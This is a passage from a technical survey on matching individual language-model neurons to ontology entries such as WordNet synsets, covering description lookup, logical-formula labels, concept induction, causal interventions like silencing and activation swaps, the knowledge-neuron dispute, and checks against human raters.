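Rewriting clearly helps, but the table doesn't show that splitting does, because both columns give results from after the split. The neurons were also the 200 most frequently active in each layer, and these may well be less specific than the average neuron.

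NeuronScope's role counts look much too high next to Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. Part of the reason may be that NeuronScope splits the drafts rather than the activations themselves, so a wordy draft can create extra roles. For example, the method of Choi and colleagues describes one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B as active on the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gives the same neuron three roles: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town in the world. These roles overlap, since Rolla is a college town and a college town is a town, so at most one of them is at the right level of generality. An ontology would help because a program can look up whether one entry lies beneath another and merge the two before calling a neuron polysemantic.

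The final descriptions can also omit a role that was in the first draft. In the one example that Liu and colleagues print in full, the first draft describes the neuron as active on words like "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions includes calculation. They cover code comments, plus signs and faulty code.

Anthropic has moved toward a different kind of description, which translates a model's internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that this was proving tractable. The company now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Each translation covers the whole pattern of activations on a particular input. It might show that the model is representing cold weather, but a mapping program would still have to work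 out which neurons are responsible.

### From free text to an entry

An embedding model turns the description and every ontology entry into vectors, and the program picks the entry whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the description's. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists this comparison among the usual ways to check a description when the right concept is already known. The task is harder here because the right concept is unknown and there are 82,115 candidates among WordNet's nouns alone.

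It is also hard to decide how similar a description and its nearest entry must be to count as a match. Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between their own descriptions and those of Bills and colleagues for the same neurons. For random neurons, most of which have poor descriptions, the average was between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on the prompt. For the thousand best-described neurons, it was between 0.88 and 0.90. With that embedding model, a cut-off of 0.8 would accept many bad matches. A program can set a better cut-off by measuring how high the similarities get between descriptions and randomly chosen entries.

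Suppose a neuron is described as "words for cold weather in several languages", and the ontology has "weather", with "cold weather" below it and "snow" and "frost" below that. "Words for" and "in several languages" describe the form of the text and could lead the search to "vocabulary" or "translation". The program should remove these phrases before searching but save them as evidence that the neuron isn't just a word detector.

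Even without those phrases, a description that is too broad can lead to a match too high in the hierarchy, as would have happened if the explainer had written "weather-related terms". Explain-and-simulate does little to prevent this. EleutherAI gives the example of an SAE feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

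A neuron that responds to cold weather can be matched too narrowly if its five strongest excerpts all happen to mention blizzards and the explainer writes "snowstorms". If the ontology has no entry for cold weather, the neuron belongs under both snow and frost, and perhaps also under winter, which is a season and is in a different branch. The description "cold" alone might even be matched to the illness.

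The solution is to use the neuron's description only to suggest candidate concepts, then test each candidate and its neighbours in the hierarchy on labelled sentences. For example, a neuron might be active on 90 of 100 sentences about snow, 85 of 100 about frost, 5 of 100 about heatwaves and 10 of 100 about rain, and on no sentences about other subjects.

| Entry | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
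| Snow | 47% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Cold weather | 92% | 88% | 0.90 |
| Weather | 100% | 48% | 0.64 |

"Cold weather" is the best match, although "snow" has slightly better recall and "weather" has perfect precision. So the reverse route still requires test sentences, but for far fewer entries. If no entry matches well and the neuron's activations fall into a few separate branches, the program should record all of those branches.

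Many descriptions, like the one listing "ab" and "LAB", have no matching entry at any level of the ontology. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the two most active features on the word "growing" captured its "-ing" form. Removing such descriptions before the lookup is safer than relying on a low similarity score to exclude them. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) argues for applying a strict filter for one subject area before building a hierarchy from the remaining features. The filtered features recovered a textbook's organisation down to its subchapters.

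As another workaround, Bills and colleagues (quoted in Willison, 2023) embedded their neuron descriptions, clustered them and asked GPT-4 to name each cluster. The resulting categories are GPT-4's, so someone would still have to match the cluster names to the ontology.

### Labels with "and", "or" and "not"

A program can avoid free text by building its labels from the ontology's entries. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, start with a list of concepts and a set of inputs on which people or software have marked each concept. They apply a threshold to the neuron's activation to get a yes-or-no signal, then search for the logical formula over the concepts that best matches it, as measured by intersection over union (IoU). One image neuron was labeled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

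The program can't try every formula, so it uses beam search. It keeps the ten best formulas found so far, combines each with every concept on the list, and keeps the ten best results, repeating this until the formulas reach a maximum length. With WordNet's 82,115 noun synsets and three ways to add a concept (AND, OR, AND NOT), one round would mean scoring about 2.5 million formulas per neuron. Doing this for half a million neurons would take a lot of computation, though the program could first limit the list to synsets that score well by themselves. Beam search can also miss the best formula if its parts score poorly by themselves. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search for vision networks that is certain to find the best formula.

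Mu and Andreas first studied 512 units in an image network trained to recognise scenes. The best single-concept label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. Formulas of length ten raised the IoU to 0.17 and listed tennis courts, baseball fields, volleyball courts and more, but excluded football fields. The unit detects sports grounds in general, so no single concept described it well.

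Of 128 randomly chosen units, 69% had a formula that made sense as a whole, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Some of the formulas that made sense combined concepts that looked unrelated. For example, the unit labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which the list of concepts had no entry for. A mapping program that works only with words would have classified this unit as polysemantic.

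The second test used a text model that predates today's transformers. The model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The concepts were the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech in either sentence, plus the amount of overlap between the two. One neuron was active mainly when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushed the model toward "contradiction", which is a crude shortcut. The better a neuron's formula fit, the less accurate the model tended to be when that neuron was active ($r = -0.60$), so a neuron with a neat label doesn't always help the model. In the image network, the relation was positive ($r = 0.31$).

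A higher score for a longer formula doesn't necessarily mean a better description, because allowing more terms can never lower the best score on the same data. In the language model, scores were still rising beyond 30 terms. Different formulas can also fit the same data equally well. Suppose the test sentences cover dogs, wolves and foxes, and a neuron is active on all the dog and wolf sentences and nothing else. "Dog OR wolf" and "canine AND NOT fox" both fit perfectly. Only sentences about other canines, such as coyotes, can distinguish the two formulas, and the program can use the ontology's hierarchy to find those canines.

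### Concept induction

Concept induction also gives logical labels, but it reasons with the hierarchy while looking for them. Its inputs are a set of positive examples $P$, a set of negative examples $N$ and an ontology $K$. It looks for a class expression $E$ such that

$$K \models E(p) \text{ for all } p \in P, \qquad K \not\models E(n) \text{ for all } n \in N$$

where $\models$ means "logically implies". If an image carries the tag "skyscraper" and the ontology states that a skyscraper is a building, then "building" applies to the image even though nobody tagged it. When no expression is perfect, the output is a list of approximations, ranked by coverage, the share of all examples that the expression puts on the correct side. Older systems called a logical reasoner many times in each run. The algorithm in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018) calls it once, which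 makes very large ontologies practical.

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, used that algorithm with a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia. They labelled the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of an image network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each neuron, $P$ contained the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and $N$ contained those that activated it to at most 20%. The images came with lists of the objects in them, and the program linked these objects to Wikipedia classes whose names matched exactly.

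Fourteen neurons were never active, and the other 50 each got a label. To test a label, Dalal and colleagues searched for it on Google Images and collected up to 200 new pictures. They ran 80% of these through the network and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of them activated the neuron. Judging by the figures, any activation above zero was enough. Twenty labels passed. These are some of the results:

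| Neuron | Label | Coverage | Pictures of the label that activate it | Other pictures that activate it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% | Yes |
| 16 | Mountain and bushes | 0.995 | 87.0% | 25.0% | Yes |
| 43 | Central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% | Yes |
| 25 | Spatula and nuts | 0.999 | 2.4% | 0.9% | No |
| 60 | Paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% | No |

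Coverage was nearly perfect for every label, including the useless ones, probably because few images activate a neuron strongly and far more don't. With 5 positives and 1,000 negatives, an expression that applies to nothing has a coverage of 1,000/1,005, or 0.995. The new pictures were therefore needed to distinguish "crosswalk" from "spatula and nuts".

The confirmation rule doesn't count false alarms, which is why neuron 43 passed. To address this, Dalal and colleagues first used the remaining 20% of the pictures to test whether each confirmed neuron had higher activations on its own label than on the others. Nineteen of the 20 did at $p < 0.05$. The exception was the neuron for "building", which activated on 81% of building pictures and 73% of other pictures. Correcting for 20 tests would leave 17 neurons significant. They then measured false alarms at higher thresholds. Counting only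 activations above 60% of the maximum lowers neuron 43's false alarm rate from 85.0% to 2.9%, though a stricter threshold must also miss more real central reservations.

Requiring several neurons to be active together also reduced false alarms. Neuron 22 alone was active on 99.4% of skyscraper pictures and 54.9% of other pictures. Four skyscraper neurons were active together on 80.6% of skyscraper pictures and 13.1% of others.

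For comparison, Dalal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the object lists for the same kind of positive and negative images and asked it for labels. Of its labels, 27 were confirmed, more than with concept induction, but only 14 of them were distinct, and many, such as "Kitchen" and "Bathroom", were close to the ten scene types that the network had learned to output. For neuron 1, GPT-4 proposed "Street Scene". Pictures of street scenes activated the neuron in 92.1% of cases, against 29.9% for other pictures. "Crosswalk" did almost exactly as well. The test can't distinguish between the two labels, because most of the other pictures show neither. Pictures of streets without crosswalks could distinguish between them, just as sentences about documents other than notes do for "note".

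Concept induction on neurons still seems to be confined to image networks. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, a November 2026 study by Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, members of the same group, applies it to photographs of crops, with an ontology of textures and other visual properties. About 27% of the 48,013 neuron-property pairs passed their tests. The earlier work on neurons that they review is also on image networks, and there is no known published application to a language model.

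The method does not require images, however. Sentences with WordNet sense tags, such as those in OneSec, could replace the annotated photographs. If a neuron is active on sentences tagged for dogs, wolves and foxes but not on those about cats, the reasoner can return "canine", even if no sentence carries that tag. This approach would need no written description of the neuron and no lookup.

The main weakness would be incomplete annotations. Concept induction counts a class as absent whenever the ontology doesn't imply it, so a negative sentence with an untagged dog would count as having no dog. Dalal and colleagues found even their richly annotated photographs too incomplete for measuring false alarms, and paid people to add missing labels to 1,050 of them. OneSec's annotations are far sparser, with only one tagged word per sentence. A language model could tag the remaining words, but it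 would have to identify each word's sense, since exact name matching would put both kinds of "note" in the same class.

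## Testing a match by changing the neurons

A neuron may separate sentences about dogs from all others almost perfectly and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation while the model is running and compare the output with that of an unchanged run.

Researchers can test a match by changing the neuron's value in three ways. Forcing sets the neuron to the value it usually has when the concept is present, but on an unrelated text. If forcing a "dog" neuron makes the model start writing about dogs, the neuron is enough to introduce the concept. Silencing ablates the neuron on a text about dogs to check whether the model's output still reflects them. Swapping, also known as an interchange intervention, copies the neuron's value from a run on one input into a run on another. It is the strictest test because the researcher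 predicts which new answer the model should give.

All of these tests can mislead. Suppose a model writes "bark" whenever its total dog signal is above 1, and two neurons each contribute 2. Silencing either one leaves a signal of 2, so the output stays the same, and a program that tests one neuron at a time would wrongly record that the model uses neither. Silencing too many neurons causes the opposite error. The model fails at everything, so the program can wrongly match those neurons to dogs. A program therefore has to test small groups as well as single neurons, and measure the effect on unrelated concepts.

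### Forcing neurons on

Suau and colleagues tried forcing in GPT-2 large. For a given WordNet sense, they took the units with the highest average precision and held each one at its median value on sentences containing that sense while the model wrote. With "Once upon a time" as the opening and "bird" as the concept, they got these continuations:

| Units forced | What the continuation was about |
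|---|---|
| 0 | A friend who used to teach high school English |
| 40 | Valuable treasures and a horse |
| 60 | An invasion of house sparrows |
| 80 | Ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings" |
| 200 | Birds chasing each other, then the word "bird" over and over |

Forcing 40 units wasn't enough and forcing 200 was too much, although 200 is only 0.048% of the model's units. For "football", they forced the top 50 units and prompted the model with their own paper's abstract. The model went on to write about a coach, passing and shooting.

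The samples for "lead" suggest that forcing these units does more than produce the word itself, even though many of them are probably word detectors. Forcing 50 units for the sense of being ahead in a race gave a passage about starting at the front and standing on a podium. Forcing 100 units for the metal gave one about nickel, zinc and copper. Neither passage contains the word "lead".

This is good evidence that the groups affect the output, but Suau and colleagues don't measure the effect in their main text. They show only samples, without counting how many continuations mention birds or forcing random units for comparison. A program could generate a few hundred continuations with the chosen units forced and a few hundred with random units forced, then have a classifier judge each one. It would also have to test smaller groups, because forcing 60 units together doesn't show which of them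 matter. The 60 may include attention and projection outputs as well as feed-forward neurons.

### Silencing them

A recent silencing experiment concerns abstract patterns that appear in many subjects, such as "the tipping point" and "winner takes all". Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, gave Qwen3.8-27B short texts and prompted it to name both the pattern and the subject. One text described how a legislature locks up once its parties drift too far apart. The unmodified model labelled the pattern a "jamming transition" and the subject political science. When Nordfors set the tipping-point neurons to zero, the model labelled the pattern a "metaphorical analogy" but still gave political science as the subject. When Nordfors silenced the politics neurons instead, the model named a related pattern, the glass transition, but gave the physics of solids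 as the subject.

The same tipping-point set removed the pattern from texts in five fields, and the sets for three other patterns each worked in three fields. Silencing the same number of random neurons in each layer changed neither answer. That control is a little weak, since random neurons may matter less. Nordfors got better evidence that the effect is specific by silencing the sets for other patterns on ten of the English texts, where the model still named the right pattern.

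However, each set that Nordfors silenced contains between 40,000 and 53,000 of the model's 1.1 million feed-forward neurons, or roughly 4%. Fewer than 28 sets of that size could fit in the model without overlap, so a full ontology would need sets that share most of their neurons. Nordfors reports that very few neurons serve only one pattern or subject. The result supports the idea that a model can represent a pattern separately from its subject, but it provides little evidence about whether concepts can be matched to single neurons.

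The published examples are also a selection, which Nordfors chose after running the test on all the texts. Silencing a set of neurons removed the pattern on most texts, but it was less common for the subject to survive as well. One of the chosen examples looks weak. For a text on the collapse of ecosystems, the model with the neurons silenced labelled the pattern as the Dunning–Kruger effect and the subject as "Ecological Nonsense", which counted as keeping the subject.

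The biggest gap for automation is that Nordfors doesn't describe how the neuron maps were made. The paper explains only the last step, which takes the strongest contributors in each layer until they carry about half of a pattern's weight. Anyone can download the sets and repeat the silencing, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to find a set for a new concept.

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, do describe their search, which uses silencing to find the neurons in the first place. They run example sentences for a concept through GPT-2 large and average the last layer's output over all tokens and sentences, which gives a single "concept vector". They feed this vector back in as an input, switch off one neuron at a time, and record how much the probabilities of a list of related words change:

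$$E = \sum_{t \in T} \left| \log p_{\text{off}}(t) - \log p_{\text{on}}(t) \right|$$

where $T$ is the word list. The neurons with the largest $E$ become the "concept neurons". Because one vector stands in for all the examples, each neuron needs only one test. With 2,000 sentences and GPT-2 large's 184,320 feed-forward neurons, that means 184,320 tests instead of about 369 million.

The saving has two drawbacks. In normal use, the first layer never receives an average of last-layer outputs, so neurons may respond to it unusually. The calculation also takes the output of the neuron's layer straight to the final prediction, skipping every layer in between. It therefore favours neurons that directly make the listed words more or less likely over those whose output later layers use.

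The neurons it finds for gender have a large effect on the model's predictions. Kavuri and colleagues gave the model short biographies and checked whether it assigned more probability to masculine or feminine words. The more probable gender matched the person's for 98.4% of the men and 95.1% of the women. Switching off a single "female" neuron cut the figure for women to 13.9% and left the figure for men at 97.6%. Switching off eleven "male" neurons cut the figure for men to 5.0%, while the figure for women rose to 99.2%. These neurons clearly affect the choice between words like "he" and "she", but that is a narrower role than representing the concept of a man or a woman.

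The hate-speech result is much less convincing. Switching off ten neurons lowered the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences to about 5 in a million. A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give each about 20 in a million. A model that does worse than that may have lost its ability to predict text of any kind, and the main evaluation includes no neutral sentences to rule this out.

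A similar doubt applies to a test with 561 pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, written for an Indian context. GPT-2 large chose the stereotyped sentence in 61.3% of pairs, and in 50.6% after Kavuri and colleagues switched off one male and one female neuron. They count 50% as ideal, but a damaged model that chose at random would also score 50%.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

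Silencing half a million neurons one at a time takes half a million runs for each prompt. Gradient attribution estimates all of these effects at once. Let $m$ be a number that measures the model's behaviour, $a(x)$ a neuron's activation on an input $x$, and $a(x')$ its activation on a contrasting input $x'$. The neuron's score is the change in its activation times the gradient:

$$\text{Attr}(a) = \big(a(x) - a(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

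The gradient is how much $m$ changes per unit of activation, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every neuron. Suppose $x$ is "The parents", $x'$ is "The parent", and $m$ is the model's preference for "are" over "is", measured in logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities). If a neuron's activation is 3.0 on the plural and 0.5 on the singular, and the gradient is 0.4, its score is $(3.0 - 0.5) \times 0.4 = 1.0$. By this estimate, the neuron accounts for one logit of the preference.

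The estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly with the activation, so it can fail when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose $m$ rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero and so is the score, even though silencing the neuron would lower $m$ by 1. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over the path between the two activations. Here the gradient is 1 for a third of the path from 0 to 3 and zero for the rest, so the score is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, which matches the actual drop in $m$. But this needs a backward pass for each point sampled on the path, and the estimate can be noisy in deep models.

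Arora and colleagues found their 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement with a method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step in the model as a fixed multiplication, using the factor that the step actually applied to this input, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals together. These changes affect only the scores. To check the chosen neurons, Arora and colleagues went back to the original model and measured

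$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the result for the full model, $m(C)$ the result with everything outside the chosen set at its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ the result with everything at its average. A second score, completeness, replaces $m(C)$ with the result when only the chosen set is at its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 5 logits, the chosen neurons alone by 4.5, the rest alone by 0.5, and neither with everything averaged, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect set scores 1 and 0.

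The 200 neurons came close to this on held-out sentences. The sentences followed four templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and 300 pairs were used to find the neurons and 40 to test them. The method counts a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Neurons also gave smaller circuits than the alternatives when Arora and colleagues used zero as the contrast instead of a paired sentence. This matters for ontologies because sentences about dogs don't come paired with versions that differ only in the dog.

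Attribution starts from a behaviour, so the program still has to find out which concept each important neuron stands for. Arora and colleagues did this for 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using the neuron descriptions from Choi and colleagues. For the Dallas question, they used attribution to find 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling any group except "state" changed the top answer.

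Changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. These neurons are probably the best examples so far of feed-forward neurons with both a readable label and a matching effect. But people chose the 23 neurons and the strength of each change, and both choices would need fixed rules before a program could make them for thousands of concepts.

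### The dispute over knowledge neurons

An ontology contains statements as well as concepts, and according to a well-known claim, individual statements have their own neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied 27,738 facts, such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin", in BERT base. For each fact, they used several differently worded prompts with the answer left blank and scored every feed-forward neuron using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most of the prompts, since a neuron that responds to only one wording should score low on the others.

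About four neurons remained per fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

Dai and colleagues also tested neurons picked by activation alone. Silencing these neurons lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling their activation lowered it by 1.3% instead of raising it. This shows that a neuron's activity has little to do with whether the model uses it. However, these neurons were active on nearly everything, with an average activation of 2.47 on text that mentioned both halves of the fact and 2.24 on random text. A neuron chosen for its average precision is selective, so it might do better.

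A 29% drop in an answer's probability may not change the model's answer. If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, the drop takes it to 0.43, and "Dublin" is still the most likely answer if the next candidate has 0.10. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this a central objection in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They cite an evaluation in which changing the knowledge neurons for a fact produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

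They also applied the method to grammar. In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular determiners "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every pair of a plural determiner and a noun, and silencing that neuron made other plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. Yet silencing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form. Grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers, which makes it harder to argue that the neurons found for facts are a special store of knowledge.

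Silencing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although the word can describe a noun that isn't plural, as in "scattered rioting". It is just more common with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons hold patterns of word use that resemble linguistic categories without quite matching them. An ontology program could easily label this neuron "plural" and miss the difference.

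Synonyms and reversed statements are good extra tests of a match. Niu and colleagues used ROME, a method that edits feed-forward weights instead of activations, to make GPT-2 XL output Rome as the capital of Canada. When they gave it "Rome is the capital of", it still continued with Italy. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". A match to a WordNet synset should hold when one of the synset's words is replaced with another.

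I don't think this sinks the attribution method, because some of the failures come from weak filtering. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, extended it to the gated neurons of Llama 2 7B. They turned each question into a multiple-choice one, so that the answer was a single letter, and compared the effect on that question with the effect on questions from other fields:

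$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average change on related questions}}{\text{average change on unrelated questions}}$$

When Chen and colleagues silenced the neurons that Dai and colleagues' method found, adapted to this format, the ratio for school subjects such as biology and physics was 1.0. Silencing the neurons had an effect, but it was no larger on their own questions than on others. Chen and colleagues then gave less weight to neurons that appeared for many questions. They multiplied each score by $\log\frac{N}{n+1}$, where $N$ is the number of questions and $n$ the number for which the neuron appears. With 552 questions, a neuron that appears for 10 gets a factor of 3.9, and one that appears for 500 gets 0.1. They also removed neurons that mainly promote the option letters and words like "and".

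With these filters, the ratio rose to 5.6 for school subjects and 36 for facts asked in different languages, with about 13 to 15 neurons per question. The ratio doesn't show whether the changes were large enough to change any answers, but an ontology program could easily copy this control by testing its "dog" neurons on prompts about cars.

A model may rely partly on components outside the feed-forward blocks to express a fact. *Knowledge Localization* (2025) argues that assuming a fact belongs to a few fixed neurons is too rigid and neglects the role of attention in expressing the fact. If so, a program might find all the relevant neurons and still be unable to control the answer by changing them.

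### Swapping in a value from another input

The test closest to ontology mapping is MIOE, a benchmark from Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*. It asks whether a researcher can change what kind of thing a model takes something to be without changing other facts about it. With Amsterdam and Australia, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt about Australia and save a chosen part of its activations at the last token of "Australia".
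2. Run it on "Amsterdam is an instance of", replacing the same part of the activations at "Amsterdam" with the saved values. The answer should change from "city" to "country".
3. Make the same replacement on a prompt asking which country Amsterdam belongs to. The answer should still be "Netherlands".

Cause is the share of swaps that change the class (step 2), and Iso is the share that preserve the other fact (step 3). The overall score, Disentangle, is their average. Replacing all of the activations at "Amsterdam" might well change the class, but the model would then tend to answer as if the question were about Australia.

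The questions come from Wikidata, WordNet and schema.org, a vocabulary for labelling web pages. The "instance of" questions cover 54 classes and 1,099 subjects, such as Amsterdam. The "subclass of" questions cover 39 classes and 1,113 subjects, which are themselves classes. Each class has its own set of other facts that a swap should leave unchanged. The benchmark keeps only the questions that the unmodified model answers correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain a failure after a swap.

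Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl compared several ways of choosing what to swap. One method learns a list of coordinates and copies those. Another learns a subspace, as a matrix $W$ whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. If $z$ is the activation vector for Amsterdam and $z'$ the one for Australia, the new vector is

$$\tilde{z} = z + W^{\top}W(z' - z)$$

This replaces the part of $z$ that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. In two dimensions, suppose $z = (4, 1)$ and $z' = (2, 5)$. Copying the first coordinate gives $(2, 1)$. Swapping along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(5, 2)$, which has the same sum as $z'$ and the same difference between its coordinates as $z$. If the model stored the class in the sum and the other facts in the difference, the diagonal swap would change only the class, which copying individual coordinates could not do.

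These are the best results for Qwen3-8B on subjects that the methods had not seen in training:

| What they swapped | Instance of: Cause | Instance of: Iso | Instance of: average | Subclass of: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.397 |
| Coordinates | 0.441 | 0.409 | 0.425 | 0.431 |
| Coordinates, trained for Iso too | 0.418 | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.440 |
| Subspace | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.496 |
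| Subspace, trained for Iso too | 0.527 | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.513 |
| Subspaces in four adjacent layers | 0.577 | 0.756 | 0.667 | 0.525 |
| Subspaces in four adjacent layers, trained for Iso too | 0.589 | 0.736 | 0.663 | 0.565 |

A swap that changed nothing would score about 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso, an average of about 0.5, because the untouched model answers every retained question correctly. Coordinates and SAE features averaged less than this. They did change many of the classes, but they damaged other facts too often. The single-layer subspaces were modestly better than 0.5 on "instance of" and close to it on "subclass of". Only the four-layer windows were clearly better, and mostly on "instance of".

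The swapped parts were also large. The coordinate method selected 2,211 of the 4,096 coordinates for "instance of", and the best single-layer subspace had 2,048 dimensions, half the space. Copying half of the model's representation of Australia is bound to transfer more than "country". The windows used only 512 dimensions in each of four layers but did better. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl take this as a sign that the relevant computation extends over several layers.

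The SAE result may be partly due to the SAEs used. This method puts the SAE's approximation of the whole vector back into the model, so approximation errors can corrupt other facts even when the right features are swapped. The SAEs also had only two or four dictionary entries per dimension, far fewer than the largest dictionaries.

Results varied widely by layer and class. Swaps in the earliest layers rarely changed the class. Those in the last layers preserved other facts but often had almost no effect on the class, probably because the model had already passed the information about the subject to later tokens. Swaps worked better for classes with regular, distinctive facts, such as airport, country, currency and university, than for broad ones such as food, material and body of water. An ontology program should therefore report results for each class, since a good average could hide failures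 across most of the upper hierarchy.

The direction of the swap mattered too. Giving an animal the value from an academic journal scored an average of 0.742, but giving a journal the value from an animal scored only 0.194. A program that tests each pair of classes in only one direction can reach the wrong conclusion about both.

MIOE looks for one part of the activations that encodes an entity's class across all 54 classes, so it doesn't directly test whether "city" and "country" each have their own neuron. Its coordinates also belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. There was therefore little reason to expect "instance of" to line up with single coordinates, and their low score isn't evidence against matching concepts to feed-forward neurons.

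A program could use the same questions to test the neurons that score best for "city" and "country". It would copy only those neurons' values from the Australia run into the Amsterdam run and check both answers. If the model then called Amsterdam a country but still placed it in the Netherlands, that would support the two matches much more strongly than any score on labelled sentences.

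## Checking automated scores against people and against controls

Most of the scores in a mapping program are generated automatically. One model writes the test sentences or descriptions, another judges them, and the researcher sees only a number. Someone has to read the texts to find out what that number means.

How often a label passes a human check depends largely on which texts the person reads. Suppose a program labels a neuron "dog", and the ten excerpts that activate it most are all about dogs. The label could still be inaccurate, because the neuron may also activate weakly on excerpts about other subjects, or not activate at all on some excerpts about dogs.

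### What people check

Feldhus and Kopf found that people in studies of this kind rate whether a description fits a unit's strongest examples, rate how readable it is, write the correct labels themselves, or judge whether changing a unit affects the model's output in the way its description implies. Human evaluation is still less common in this field than in related language research. Feldhus and Kopf suggest that this is because polysemantic units are hard and expensive to label, and because the field has traditionally made explanations for experts.

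Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write descriptions of neurons and to evaluate existing ones. The contractors' descriptions were better than GPT-4's. Their evaluations were used to test the explanation score, because a description might help GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations in a way no person could follow, and so get a high score without explaining anything. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores. That supports using the score to choose between descriptions, but the preferred description can still be wrong.

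Models now write descriptions about as well as people do. EleutherAI found in 2024 that model-written explanations of SAE features were similar to human ones, and the automatic descriptions from Choi and colleagues outscored an expert's. But matching people does not show that a description is correct, because a person who sees only the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly can make the same mistakes as a model.

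Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a method on units whose meaning they already know. Atkinson and Feucht describe a 2023 study by Singh and colleagues, who built artificial units that measured how close a text was to a known phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". Their method recovered 88% of the phrases, and about 67% when they added noise or restricted the texts it could use. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are somewhat inflated, because the texts came from the same dataset as the phrases. Researchers could test an ontology program the same way, by adding a few hundred artificial neurons, each built to respond to one entry, and counting how many the program labels correctly.

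### A crowdsourced check across all activations

Most crowdsourced studies show people the inputs that most activate a unit and ask whether the description fits. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a description fits a neuron's activations on all inputs. The study covers only two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but the method should carry over to text.

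One study measured the correlation between a neuron's activation on each image and the presence of the labelled concept. The model supplies the activations, but people have to judge whether the concept is present. At $0.004 per judgement, having three people judge each of the 50,000 test images would cost $600 per label. A small random sample is cheap but nearly useless for a rare concept, since 90 random images may not include any lizards.

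Oikarinen and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which draws the informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. They drew image $i$ with probability

$$q_i \propto \left|\hat{a}_i\,\hat{c}_i + 0.001\right|$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat{c}_i$ is a cheap estimate of whether the concept is present, both standardised. The estimate came from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. An image that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling then counts for only a fiftieth as much in the result. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same error, both in simulations and with real raters. Sampling by squared activation alone did less well but still clearly beat random sampling, which is useful to know if no cheap estimate of the concept is available.

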